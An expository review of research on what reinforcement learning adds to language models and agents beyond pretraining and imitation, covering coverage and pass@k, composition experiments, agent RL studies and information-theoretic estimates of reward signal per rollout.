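The ratio is above 1 only when $p$, the probability that the agent makes each edit, is above one third. If the agent starts by making each edit 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.33, and RL trains it to make the full repair. If it starts at 20%, the ratio is 0.5, and RL makes both edits rarer until the agent leaves the code alone and passes half the time. In both cases, the agent could make both edits from the start, and the reward function was the same.

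Barzilai and colleagues also prove that if the right choice at every step raises the chance of success by at least some fixed proportion, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. They argue that ordinary reasoning problems usually meet this condition, because a partly correct solution is more likely to succeed than a wrong one.

Some problems give no such partial advantage. In a parity problem, the model must multiply together certain digits from a row, each 1 or −1, without being told which ones to use. A wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one digit helps only if all the others are correct too. With 20 digits and a model that chooses at random, the right choice about one digit multiplies the chance of success by only about 1.000002. The number of updates needed can then grow exponentially with the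 number of digits.

The favourable result counts how many updates the model needs but leaves out how many attempts it makes. Barzilai and colleagues assume that the model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, and they train only on the successes. The result therefore helps little with the twenty-step problem, where the model would practically never reach a first success.

### Three regimes

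Starting conditions also seem to explain why some experiments on composition fail. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned individual calculations and was then trained with RL on chains of three to five of them. It improved if its SFT data had included chains of two, but not if it had seen only single calculations. *Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' RL included pairs, which Llama could already solve sometimes, whereas RL in *Select and Improve* began with longer chains.

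In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on the state of the base model, and proposes two measurements to take before RL. The first is how often the model produces complete solutions, estimated by pass@k with as many attempts as practical. The second is how reliably it performs each primitive when the prompt specifies the operation and supplies any earlier result it needs. Qu scores a problem by its weakest primitive, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail. Together, the two measurements define three regimes.

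| Regime | Does each primitive work alone? | Do complete solutions appear in sampling? | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Yes | Yes | Ordinary RL |
| Composition-limited | Yes | Rarely or never | RL if it can reach a reward; otherwise examples of combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Acquisition-limited | No | Rarely or never | Mid-training, SFT or distillation that teaches the missing primitives |

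In the remaining case, a model solves the whole problem but fails the tests of the problem's supposed parts. Qu treats this as a sign that the model uses another method or has memorised the answer, or that the tests are faulty.

An experimenter can also give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it completes the rest. If the coding agent repairs the invoice once it is told which file to open, it can probably make the edit but has trouble choosing where to begin.

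Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, with 9 becoming 2. Each problem required two to four operations and used both kinds. The reward was 1 only if every step was correct. The table shows three small models' success rates on single attempts before and after the same RL training.

| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
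|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Both Qwen models still solved none after RL, so a model can perform every operation it needs and still learn nothing from RL. A hundred examples of combinations were enough to produce some complete solutions, and RL could then make them much more common.

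Gemma improved without such examples. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, Gemma had about a 64% chance of solving none of the 150, so a score of zero on the test didn't mean that it had no successes in training. Qu doesn't give the same count for the Qwen models, so it is plausible but untested that these rare successes explain the difference between the models.

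Testing primitives individually was less informative. Qu trained another set of models on F and then on 300 combinations, so they saw G only in combinations. These models almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, yet RL raised their success on combinations from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring primitives predicts the results of RL better than measuring complete solutions alone.

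Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that learning the component skills matters more than the score before RL. They compared their separate-skills model with models that had trained on a small share of the mixed questions and had similar scores before RL. Only the separate-skills model gained much from RL. But models with similar average scores can have their successes spread differently across problems, which affects how much RL can learn from them.

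### How often a group contains a success

The chance that a GRPO group contains at least one success is pass@k, where $k$ is the group size.

| Success rate on one attempt | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contribute no reward signal. At 20%, most groups contain both successes and failures. Rare successes can be enough to start from, because each one makes similar attempts more likely, so later groups contain more successes. But training may end before this happens.

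Two models with the same average score can also differ greatly in how much they can learn. Suppose both score 10%, but one has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the other always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model succeeds at least once in 57% of its groups of eight attempts at the same problem, nearly always alongside failures. The second gets identical rewards within every group, so GRPO gives it no learning signal.

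Theoretical work on coverage supports this focus on complete solutions. As Qu explains, *The Coverage Principle* (Fan Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that later training and search depend on a pretrained model's coverage as well as its next-token loss. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how coverage affects exploration. According to Barzilai and colleagues, it shows that RL methods in many cases need good coverage to succeed.

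Next-token loss can miss poor coverage for the same reason perplexity can, and scores after SFT can also be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that models with higher scores after SFT sometimes ended up worse after identical RL. How often models succeeded at least once in many attempts predicted the final result much better.

### What next-token training has to supply first

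In these experiments, next-token training taught the model the basic skills and got it to produce at least some complete solutions often enough to be rewarded. Those solutions can be shorter than the ones the model will eventually produce. Yuan and colleagues improved results on chains of five by rewarding successes only on pairs. Similarly, the coding agent might learn from text how to read logs and edit code, then practise on faults that need one or two edits before attempting larger repairs.

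Researchers have tested how RL's effects depend on the training that comes before it. According to Qu, *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that changing the mixture of pretraining data changed which patterns of behaviour RL later strengthened. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue controlled all three stages and found that RL helped most on tasks near the limit of what the model could already do. They also found that using part of a fixed amount of compute for mid-training could substantially improve how well the results of RL carried over to new problems.

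Mid-training can teach a missing primitive, such as how to read an unfamiliar log format, or make a combination of known primitives more likely. The latter may take few examples in a simple task. In Qu's experiment, 100 were enough to make RL work for both Qwen models. In real software, it is much harder to identify the primitives or tell whether a model lacks one. Most of these studies also used small models and invented tasks.

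RL can begin before pretraining is complete. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied RL to copies of a model saved at different points during pretraining. Qu reports that reasoning improved substantially even when they began RL relatively early. Applying RL directly to these copies could improve the success rate both on a single attempt and across many attempts, while SFT followed by RL tended to make answers the model could already produce more likely.

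This suggests that SFT can narrow a model's range of solutions before RL begins, and that some of the sharpening researchers attribute to RL depends on the earlier SFT. SFT can't explain all of the sharpening, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics when RL began from purely pretrained models.

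## Do the results change when the model acts in an environment?

In most of the experiments on mathematics, a model wrote its whole answer without receiving any new information. An agent can learn facts from its environment that are in neither its weights nor the task description, so RL might have more to add for agents.

### What a second step adds

Suppose the coding agent has to find which of 1,024 old edits broke the invoice. It can test the version halfway through the history, learn which half contains the faulty edit, and repeat the process on that half. Ten tests identify the edit with certainty. If each attempt instead allows only one test before the agent has to name the edit, 512 candidates remain and its guess has a 1 in 512 chance of being right. The agent then has a 12% chance of naming the right edit at least once in 64 attempts, and an 86% chance in 1,024 attempts. Ten tests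 in a row work much better because the agent uses the earlier results to choose each new test, whereas it carries no information between separate attempts.

Zhai and colleagues built this difference into a measure they call PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of interaction. They estimate it the same way as pass@k, separately for each $T$. At $T=0$ the agent can't use its tools, so the measure is ordinary pass@k.

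In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered HotpotQA questions with a single search tool. For each question, the tool searched ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and returned the best match. In "bridge" questions, such as what nationality a film's director is, the second query is supposed to depend on the first result. With 32 attempts at each question and one search per attempt, the model solved about 65% of 100 bridge questions. Doubling the number of attempts added 2.4 percentage points, while allowing a second search in each attempt added 7.

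However, with 64 attempts per question and one search per attempt, the model solved 67 of the 100 questions. Allowing up to five searches raised this only to 77, so most of these questions didn't strictly need two searches. With only ten paragraphs to choose from, a single query may find the one containing the answer, and the model may already know the rest. The argument about dependent steps is sound, but it clearly applies to only about ten questions in this test.

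### One model trained in two ways

Zhai and colleagues then trained two copies of the model on the same 200 questions, one with SFT on a single trajectory per question and the other with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts and a reward of 1 for a matching answer. Half of the questions were bridge questions, and half were comparisons, in which the agent looks up two things independently. Mathematics problems without a tool served as a control. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt when it had the tool.

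| Test problems | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the original model scored 36% on a single attempt and the RL-trained model scored 34%. The RL-trained model matched the original at about four attempts and scored four points higher at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where the base model gained on the RL-trained one as attempts increased. Zhai and colleagues conclude that, on tasks whose steps depend on each other, RL expands the range of problems a model can solve and imitation shrinks it.

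### How much of the claim survives

The difference between 77 and 81 comes from six questions. The RL-trained model solved five that the original never solved, and failed on one that the original did solve. If the two models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these questions, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. SFT gained three questions and lost seven, and a split at least that uneven would occur 34% of the time. So neither change from the original model is clearly more than chance.

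Comparing the two trained models directly gives stronger evidence. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of them solved, the RL model solved nine. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but this is the most uneven of the three comparisons, so the 2% somewhat overstates the evidence.

Zhai and colleagues argue that the gain over the original model is not sampling noise. They simulated new sets of 64 attempts using each question's observed success rate. On average, the RL model solved 5.0 questions that the original model did not, and failed 2.7 that the original model solved. But the simulation assumes that the original model would never solve a question it had failed 64 times. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so the original model may have been able to solve some of the five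 questions.

The lead also depended on when training stopped. A version saved at step 850 of the 1,000-step run solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the original model. Another RL run, with a small bonus for retrieving unusual combinations of paragraphs, also solved 78. A hardware problem had stopped that run at step 700.

It is also odd that RL made single attempts at bridge questions less successful, since the reward measures single-attempt success. A model whose attempts became more varied and less reliable would produce the same crossing curves, and the untrained model might too at a higher temperature. Zhai and colleagues sampled only at a temperature of 0.7, and they list testing other temperatures among the most important remaining checks.

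On comparison questions, RL raised single-attempt success from 19% to 28% when the agent could search up to five times. With a limit of two searches, the original model scored 32% and the RL-trained one 30%. The original model got worse when it was allowed more searches than it needed, and RL mostly prevented that.

The SFT examples were a weak form of imitation. No expert had attempted the questions, and the researchers filled in a template from HotpotQA's annotations, which list the paragraphs containing the evidence. In each example, an imaginary expert searches for the exact title of the first paragraph, then the exact title of the second, and answers. No search fails, and the expert may use a title that an agent couldn't work out from the question. The actions therefore depend on knowledge the learner lacks, which is the weakness Ortega and colleagues described. The RL-trained model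 also had more experience, learning from 16,000 of its own attempts, while the SFT model learned from 200 short examples.

The experiment still shows that RL on these 200 questions prepared the model better for bridge questions than SFT on templated examples did. It doesn't establish that reward is better than imitation in general. To show that, Zhai and colleagues would need demonstrations from an agent that had actually searched, including some of its failed queries.

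### What changed in the searches

SFT reduced the variety of the model's searches. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the original model produced 40 different sequences of queries on average, the RL-trained model 45 and the SFT model 15. Nearly 98% of the SFT model's sequences did not appear in the original model's attempts at the same question, compared with 84% for the RL-trained model. A second batch of 64 attempts from the original model would also contain many sequences missing from the first, so the 84% doesn't mean that RL mostly produced new behaviour.

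Less variety can't fully explain why the SFT model did worse. Its success rate on bridge questions rose from 27% with one attempt to 73% with 64, a larger rise than the original model's. It started lower than the original model, which suggests that it was also worse at choosing queries or using their results.

Zhai and colleagues read the attempts at the five questions that only the RL-trained model solved. The original model usually retrieved the right first paragraph, but then rephrased its first query, wrote a second one that was too specific, or picked the wrong name from the text. The RL-trained model made almost the same first search, then copied the right name into its second query. In these cases, the original model could already find the relevant text, and RL improved how it used that text.

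Overall, they conclude that RL reweighted the original model's strategies, making those that tend to lead to a right answer more common. As evidence, they cite the original model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's successful attempts. It was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning around them, so they infer that RL changed mainly the reasoning. But the queries often repeat names from the question or the last result, which would make them easier to predict regardless of what RL changed.

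They also gave each model the search results the other had collected, to separate the effect of searching from the effect of reading. The four combinations of searcher and reader each answered between 10 and 12 of about 80 questions correctly, which is too small a difference to show where the improvement came from.

If reweighting is the right explanation, the original model could already perform each step needed to answer the five extra questions, and RL made the whole sequence likely enough to appear in 64 attempts. The questions are then newly reachable in the same sense as the twenty-step problem.

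### Exploring plans instead of actions

GRPO can learn from a task only if at least one attempt succeeds, however long the attempts are. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) made first successes more common by changing how an agent explores during training.

Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy in words. The program samples the strategy at a high temperature and everything after it at a lower one, so that the strategies vary but the agent carries each one out carefully. After a failure, the program sometimes shows the agent its failed strategy, with any error messages, and prompts it to criticise the strategy and write a new one. It also sometimes shows the agent a successful strategy as inspiration for a different one.

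In one phone task, the agent has to create a note with the extension ".txt", but the dialog box defaults to ".md". The agent can change the extension only through a drop-down menu. In 16 ordinary samples, a model with 3 billion parameters kept tapping the file name at slightly different points. When it wrote varied strategies first, its taps landed in several parts of the dialog box, including the menu.

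A modest increase in how often the agent chooses the right plan can make a group of attempts much more likely to contain a success. Suppose the coding agent picks the right approach to the invoice in 2% of attempts, and half of those succeed. Its success rate is 1%, so about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If varied strategies lead it to pick the right approach in 10% of attempts, and half of those still succeed, its success rate rises to 5% and about 34% of groups contain a success.

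Szot and colleagues tested strategy-guided exploration with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in four environments: programming, phone control, household tasks in a text simulation, and simulated apps with hundreds of functions. In the programming environment, the agent could read the output of a failed program and try again. The untrained model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Strategy-guided exploration solved 73% on single attempts, compared with 64% for the best of the other RL methods. In the household simulation, its single-attempt success rate also exceeded the untrained model's rate over many attempts. In the phone and app environments, it exceeded the untrained model's many-attempt rate only when it had several attempts itself.

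Ordinary GRPO raised single-attempt success towards the untrained model's ceiling but did not pass it in any of the four environments. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. This is evidence against the idea that acting in an environment is enough to make RL add new solutions.

The comparison between 73% and 69% isn't entirely fair to the untrained model, because its 2,048 attempts were independent, while the agent in training received reports of earlier failures at the same problem. A better test would give the untrained model the same reports and let it explore strategies in the same way. Szot and colleagues found that sampling strategies at a high temperature and actions at a lower one raised the untrained model's success within 16 attempts. Better exploration might therefore have let it solve some of the problems that seemed beyond it, without any change to its weights.

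They also tested the trained agents on unseen tasks. The table shows the percentage solved in a single attempt.

| Environment | Before RL | GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Simulated apps | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The agents also improved on new tasks, so they had done more than memorise solutions to their training problems. Single-attempt scores can't show whether the untrained models would have solved the same tasks with more attempts.

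The method also depends on what the model learned before RL. A further test used 144 programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times each. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved more with strategies than without, while a model with 600 million parameters stayed close to zero either way. A model can explore plans only if it can already think of several sensible ones and carry them out.

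### What RL adds after imitation

Developers usually apply RL to agents that have already learned from demonstrations. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured what each stage added for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. The model was fine-tuned on 892 successful trajectories from MiniMax-M2.5, a stronger model, then trained with GRPO on 343 tasks. The agent did everyday work with tools, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, and it trained inside several scaffolds that people use. The table shows its results on the ClawEval benchmark when run in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls.

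| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 26.1% | 36.2% | 45.1% |
| At least one success in three | 39.8% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| Three successes in three | 14.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |

SFT raised the share of tasks the agent solved at least once by 12 percentage points and the share it solved three times by 7. RL then raised these shares by another 4 and 10 points, respectively. In this setting, imitating a stronger model mostly widened the range of tasks the agent could do, and RL mostly made it more reliable.

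The balance was different in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents, where RL raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts from 35.4% to 51.5%. Codex doesn't easily accept new tools, so the researchers described the benchmark's tools in files that the agent had to read. RL may have taught the agent a way of using these tools that the demonstrations had not taught well. Three attempts are too few to tell whether the fine-tuned model would have solved the extra tasks with more tries.

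Yu and colleagues also compared 100 trajectories from before RL with 100 from after. In one scaffold, general shell commands fell from 23% of tool calls to 14% as the agent made more use of tools built for the task. In Codex, the agent more often checked what it had written and more often completed a task after a command had failed, but error recovery remained the weakest of the abilities they measured. They suspect that RL alone may not be enough to teach error recovery and that developers may need data made for that purpose. Error recovery is a large part of search-and-exploit competence, so this limit matters more than the overall scores suggest.

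RL can also make an agent better than the model that produced its demonstrations. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 5 to 50 million parameters from random weights. The agents first imitated successful trajectories from a much larger model and then received RL. In one environment, a household game, the agent has to ask for details missing from the request, such as where an object should go. The larger model, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, completed 67.9% of the test tasks. An agent with 5 million parameters averaged 74.4% over three RL runs. An agent of that size trained only by imitation reached 51.5%, even with about twice as many demonstrations.

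The result was less favourable in WebShop. RL alone finished at 50.0% success during training, and RL combined with continued supervision from expert examples reached 67.2%, still below the expert's 70%. An agent of the same size, trained only by imitation on about twice as many examples, scored 56.8%. For shopping, more demonstrations may have been at least as useful as RL.

The researchers also trained a 12.6-million-parameter agent to play Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, from images of the screen. Imitation alone brought it to an average of 9 achievements per episode. After 50 million decisions with RL and some continued supervision, it averaged 18.5. Collecting a diamond requires progressively better tools, and the game rewards achievements along the way, so the agent could learn the early steps before it reached the diamond. An agent repairing an invoice, by contrast,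 usually gets no reward until the test passes.

These small agents had not learned from web text, but their demonstrators had. The experiments show that an agent can learn enough from demonstrations to start RL in a narrow environment, but not how it would have found its first successes without demonstrations.

### Learning from what the environment returns

A trajectory also contains everything the environment returned. Developers usually leave that text out of the SFT loss. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested whether this wastes useful information. They used the loss

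$$\text{loss} = \frac{L_{\text{agent}} + \lambda L_{\text{env}}}{N_{\text{agent}} + \lambda N_{\text{env}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{agent}}$ is the next-token loss summed over the $N_{\text{agent}}$ tokens the agent wrote, and $L_{\text{env}}$ is the same sum over the $N_{\text{env}}$ tokens the environment returned. The usual method sets $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = 1$, the model learns to predict both kinds of token equally, much as it does in pretraining.

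Researchers fine-tuned Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 trajectories of work in a terminal, then gave all of them the same GRPO training on different tasks. The table shows the larger model's results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on actions only | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| The same, then GRPO | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| SFT on actions and terminal output | 7.9% | 22.5% |
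| The same, then GRPO | 11.0% | 27.0% |

After SFT on actions alone, RL made single attempts more reliable, but the model solved one fewer of the 89 tasks within 16 attempts. After SFT on both, the same RL procedure let the model solve four more. An experimenter who saw only the first result would conclude that RL sharpens existing abilities, but might conclude that it expands what a model can do after seeing only the second.

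The final gap between the two RL-trained models is three tasks, not much more than the sampling error. Models trained to predict the output also did better on 225 code-editing problems that none of the models had trained on. After output-prediction training and RL, the smaller model solved 13.9% in one attempt, compared with 9.7% for the version trained on actions alone. For the larger model, the difference was only 1.5 points.

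One probable reason is that SFT on actions alone made the models worse at predicting terminal output than before any fine-tuning. Training on both actions and terminal output prevented this loss. After RL, the models trained on both also kept more variety in the details of their commands, such as settings and file paths. Raising the actions-only model's temperature until its output was equally varied didn't close the gap, so the kind of variety mattered. In one task that only the model trained on both could solve, it changed a virtual machine's settings one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked.

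An expert demonstration shows only what happened after the expert's actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents try their own alternative actions at each point in an expert's trajectory and record what happened, without any reward. For example, if the expert entered a valid date on a booking site, the agent might enter an invalid one and see the error message.

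They used these records in two ways. In the first, the model learns to predict the result of each action, whether its own or the expert's, which resembles mid-training. It then imitates the expert as usual. In the second, the model compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and learns to produce the explanation followed by the action. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in five of the eight environments they tested.

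| Environment | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household text game (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments in text | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments for each of three models. On WebShop, they did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. Interacting with the environment seems to have been essential. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing what alternative actions led to, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

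These results suggest that some of RL's advantage over imitation comes from the model seeing the consequences of its own actions, which doesn't require a reward. Adding reward afterwards still helped. With GRPO applied in three of the environments, models that had first learned from their own alternative actions did better than those that had only imitated. Models trained with GRPO without any demonstrations did worst, and their training was unstable.

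The method still needs an expert to show which action was better. It also returns to the expert's trajectory after each alternative action, so the agent sees the immediate result of a mistake but gets no practice recovering from several in a row.

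## How can so small a reward signal change a model so much?

RL often improves agents a great deal. Yet in most of these experiments, the reward was a single pass or fail at the end of an attempt that could run to thousands of tokens, while next-token training gives feedback at every token. Some people conclude that RL can add very little to a model, so nearly all of an agent's competence must come from prediction. Given how much RL often improves agents, either this argument has a gap or a small amount of information can matter a lot.

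### Bits per rollout

Information theory measures the information in a result by how surprising the result is. If the model gave an event a probability of $p$, the event conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fair coin toss conveys one bit, and an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 conveys ten. The next-token loss is the same quantity in different units, and dividing it by 0.69 converts it to bits.

A pass-or-fail reward has only two possible values. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in one rollout's reward is the binary entropy:

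$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Information in a pass | Information in a failure | Average per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |

A pass/fail reward gives at most one bit of information per rollout on average, and it reaches one bit only when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 88 rollouts to get one bit. Most of that information comes from the rare passes, which also makes training noisy.

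Seeing the right answer usually gives more information than testing a guess. Suppose the coding agent assigns a 50% probability to rounding as the cause of the invoice bug, 30% to the discount and 20% to currency conversion. Reading the cause in a log gives it 1.49 bits on average. If it instead picks a cause according to these probabilities and tests it, the result gives it 0.91 bits on average.

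The gap is far wider when there are many possible answers. A line of text gives the model the next token directly, while a model that knew nothing and had to guess it from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of being right at least once.

### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applies this reasoning to current training methods in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Specifying one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model knows how common each token is. A model that also uses the preceding text gets about 3 bits of information from each token for most of its pretraining. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity by the length of its training text and again gets about 3 bits per token. The check is rough, because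 OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size and the calculation assumes that each weight can store about 30 bits.

For RL, Ord starts from the roughly 12,000 tokens that the first DeepSeek-R1 used on an AIME problem, which means less than one bit of information for every 10,000 tokens. Agent tasks are longer. OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time on METR tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that each attempt took about a million output tokens. He estimates that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

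Ord notes that these are upper limits, and that a model may not absorb all the information available from either source. Rewards for partial success could also convey more than one bit. He suspects that RL's low information content makes models narrower without making them worse at the tasks they train on. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord expects RL to produce fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining, which covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targets. The experimental evidence is mixed. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits his view, but in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, RL on strings of letters also improved performance on Countdown.

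The one-bit limit applies only to the reward, but a rollout also contains what the environment returned. Suppose the coding agent reads in a project's instructions that the tests need an unusual command, uses it and repairs the invoice. Rewarding that attempt makes the agent more likely to use the command again, although the command came from the project's files. Ord's figures therefore fit mathematics done without tools better than they fit work in an environment.

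### Bits of selection

Another way to compare the stages is to ask how much each one raises the probability of success. A stage that raises it from $p_0$ to $p_1$ supplies

$$\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

bits of selection. Suppose a model with random weights would succeed with probability $10^{-100}$, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. These are made-up numbers for illustration. Imitation then supplies $\log_2(10^{97}) \approx 322$ bits, and RL supplies $\log_2(900) \approx 10$. Both figures are compatible with RL being very useful, since an agent that succeeds nine times in ten is worth far more than one that succeeds once in a thousand.

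The split depends heavily on the length of the answer. A probability of $10^{-100}$ is the chance of randomly typing one particular 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000. If the answer had 40 tokens and the other numbers stayed the same, imitation would supply about 654 bits. Much of that information would cover spelling, grammar and programming syntax, which a model needs for almost any task.

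Because no probability can exceed 1, a last stage that starts from a probability of 0.1% can also supply at most about ten bits. RL contributes more when the starting probability is lower, as in the twenty-step example, where it supplies about 65 bits.

The written reasoning of current models gives some evidence that RL changes them only modestly. A reward that depends only on the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so if RL had rebuilt these models, their reasoning might by now look like strings of unrelated words. Most of it is still recognisable English. This is good evidence that RL hasn't replaced what the models learned from text, but weaker evidence that it has added nothing important, because familiar words and symbols can also express new ideas, as they do in mathematics.

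### Why a few bits can be enough

A reward carries far less information than a log of the task, but nearly all of it concerns whether the task succeeded. A 10,000-token log of an engineer repairing the invoice might give a predictor 30,000 bits, most of them about the wording of her comments, the names of the files and the order in which she opened them. Next-token training weights all these bits equally, and it improves repairs only to the extent that better repairs help prediction.

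A single bit of reward can also cause a large change in the weights. The reward sets only the sign and size of a policy-gradient update, and the update has a component for every weight being trained.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a simple proof that a signal can carry little information and still improve a model a lot. Suppose researchers finish $N$ training runs and then use a marking program to choose one. Their choice can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits about how the program marks answers, which is three bits for eight runs. But one bit can be enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one.

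*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) gives the most direct experimental evidence. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, while changing only 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits). The model reached 91% accuracy, within 5% of the result from training all its weights. With fewer than 100 trainable numbers, SFT barely improved on the original model, even on the training problems. SFT worked best with at least a million.

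This fits the idea that SFT has to store many details of its examples, while RL can raise the score with a much smaller change. The 13 numbers had such a large effect only because they adjusted a model with 7 billion weights that had already learned arithmetic and English. GSM8K is also easy for models of this size, so the result doesn't show that 208 bits would be enough for a task the model almost always fails.

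Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, applies the same reasoning in its advice on adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. It recommends smaller adapters for RL because policy-gradient methods extract only about one bit of information per attempt.

The poor results of rejection fine-tuning in Yuan and colleagues' experiment are weaker evidence for this explanation. That method gives feedback at every token, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information they contained was that the answers had passed.

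Another, more speculative explanation for why RL can work so quickly is that, during pretraining, the updates that would improve invoice repairs may be lost among updates for every other kind of text. Models often improve rapidly when developers reduce the size of each update late in pretraining, perhaps because less noise lets them learn finer distinctions. RL may produce a similar improvement on a single kind of task instead of across all text.

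### Why RL needs a good starting point

If RL works because the model needs only a few bits, it should fail when the model needs many. Zhai and colleagues' RL-trained agent learned from 16,000 attempts, so its rewards conveyed at most 16,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, next-token training provides that much information in about 5,300 tokens, or roughly ten pages of text. That might be enough for a model to learn when to search again, but not to learn English.

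This agrees with the evidence on coverage, and it gives mid-training two purposes: to raise the success rate, so each rollout conveys more information, and to reduce how much RL still has to change. Pretraining does the same on a larger scale. Agents that learned Atari games without pretraining had to learn everything from the score, including how to interpret the screen, and needed vast amounts of play.

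AlphaZero also learned from scratch, but it had much more feedback than one result per game. It played against itself, so its opponent was always about equally strong and the results stayed informative. It also used a search program to examine each position, and trained its network to predict which moves the search rated best. This gave it detailed feedback on every move without any human examples. The limit of one bit per rollout therefore applies to rewards that give only a single pass-or-fail result, and systems that learn from their own experience can have other sources of information.

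### How much compute does RL need?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also tries to measure how quickly models improve with more RL compute, by comparing two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times more compute per answer raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later chart shows a similar trend, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3.

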